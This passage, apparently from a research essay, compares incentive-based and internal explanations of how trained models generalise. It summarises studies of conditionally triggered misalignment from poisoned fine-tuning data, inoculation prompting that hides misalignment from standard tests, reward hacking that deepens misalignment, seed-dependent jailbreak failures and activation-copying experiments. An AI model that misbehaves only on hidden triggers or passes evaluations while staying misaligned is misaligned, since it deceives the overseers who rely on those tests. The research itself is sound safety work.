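Defenders of incentive explanations can reply that these failures come from describing the training in too little detail. "A reward for reaching coins" leaves out where the coins were, and "a reward for passing tests" leaves out what the prompt permitted. On this view, adding such details restores the explanation without examining circuits.

Good evidence supports this reply. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which contained a poisonous ingredient and were all for fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. Someone who had read the recipes could have guessed that questions about fishing were worth testing.

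The same researchers found that inoculation prompting can hide misalignment instead of removing it. Models fine-tuned this way passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one from training, sometimes even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies use the technique. Here too, knowing the training data in detail helps show where to test for misbehavior. The explanation loses little generality, because the same description of the data applies to every random seed.

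But the effect of a detail can be hard to predict. Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the permissive view of hacking beforehand, through about 56,000 synthetic documents. This worked by every test of the model's stated beliefs, and the model defended the view even under challenge. After it learned to hack, however, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Individual runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the models without the documents. Most people would have made the wrong prediction from a complete list of the training data. Some misalignment had appeared before the reinforcement learning began. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's association between hacking and misalignment, but this explanation came after the fact.

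The copies of BERT were trained on identical data with an identical reward, so describing either in more detail cannot explain the differences between them. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the classifier varied. A description that includes these covers only a single run, so the incentive explanation loses the generality that was its main advantage.

#### When the internal explanation covers more

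In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave a city's coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. In every fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test mixed the two groups.

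The models' final pretraining errors were within 5 percent of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Yang and Park also took ten runs and combined the starting weights of each with the data orders of the others. Neither the starting weights nor the data order alone predicted how well a new combination would do. A description of the training detailed enough to predict performance would therefore have to specify the exact combination, and would apply to only one model.

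What the better models had in common was internal. Their activations arranged the cities in a way that reflected real geography. Yang and Park tested whether this mattered by training weak models to match a strong model's activations in the fifth layer, h₅, while they processed ordinary pretraining text x. This meant minimizing

‖h₅(x; weak model) − h₅(x; strong model)‖²

They kept applying this pressure during fine-tuning, and the accuracy of two weak models on the mixed test rose to 27 and 28 percent. When they instead trained the weak models to match the strong model's outputs on the same text, accuracy stayed at about 7 percent. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the cities' true coordinates raised accuracy from 17 to 90 percent, while shuffled coordinates had no effect.

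Training a model to match another's outputs is an incentive in the strict sense, since it rewards particular outputs. This training did not pass on the ability, but the copying was incomplete, as the share of next tokens on which the models agreed rose only from 81 percent to 83 or 84 percent. Yang and Park also copied activations between language models with 160 million weights. Accuracy on a test of two-step questions was then 40.3 percent, compared with 25.6 percent in a control, but copying activations worked only with the deeper layers.

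In this case, the argument from coverage favors the internal explanation. The explanation that a model's activations contain an accurate map of both groups of cities applies to strong models from different seeds and to weak models that acquired the map from them, while a complete training history applies to only one run. But Yang and Park identified a representation, not a circuit, so how the models use the map is still unknown.

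An explanation based on incentives can still apply across models if it predicts rates instead of individual outcomes. Of the 278 models, 15 scored at least 30 percent on the mixed test, so about 5 percent of models trained from new seeds should do so too. Rates may depend on the training data even when individual outcomes don't. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that which prompts a model fails to refuse depends mainly on its pretraining run, while how often it fails depends more on the data.

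Knowing how often a training recipe produces a given behavior helps a developer choose between recipes, but it is less useful to one who can afford only one large run and needs to know what that run produced. Yang and Park found that only two of the 15 models that later did well were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining error. When they ranked the models by a simple test of their activations before fine-tuning, seven of the 15 were in the top tenth. Choosing from that top tenth raised the chance of picking a good model from about one in 20 to one in four.
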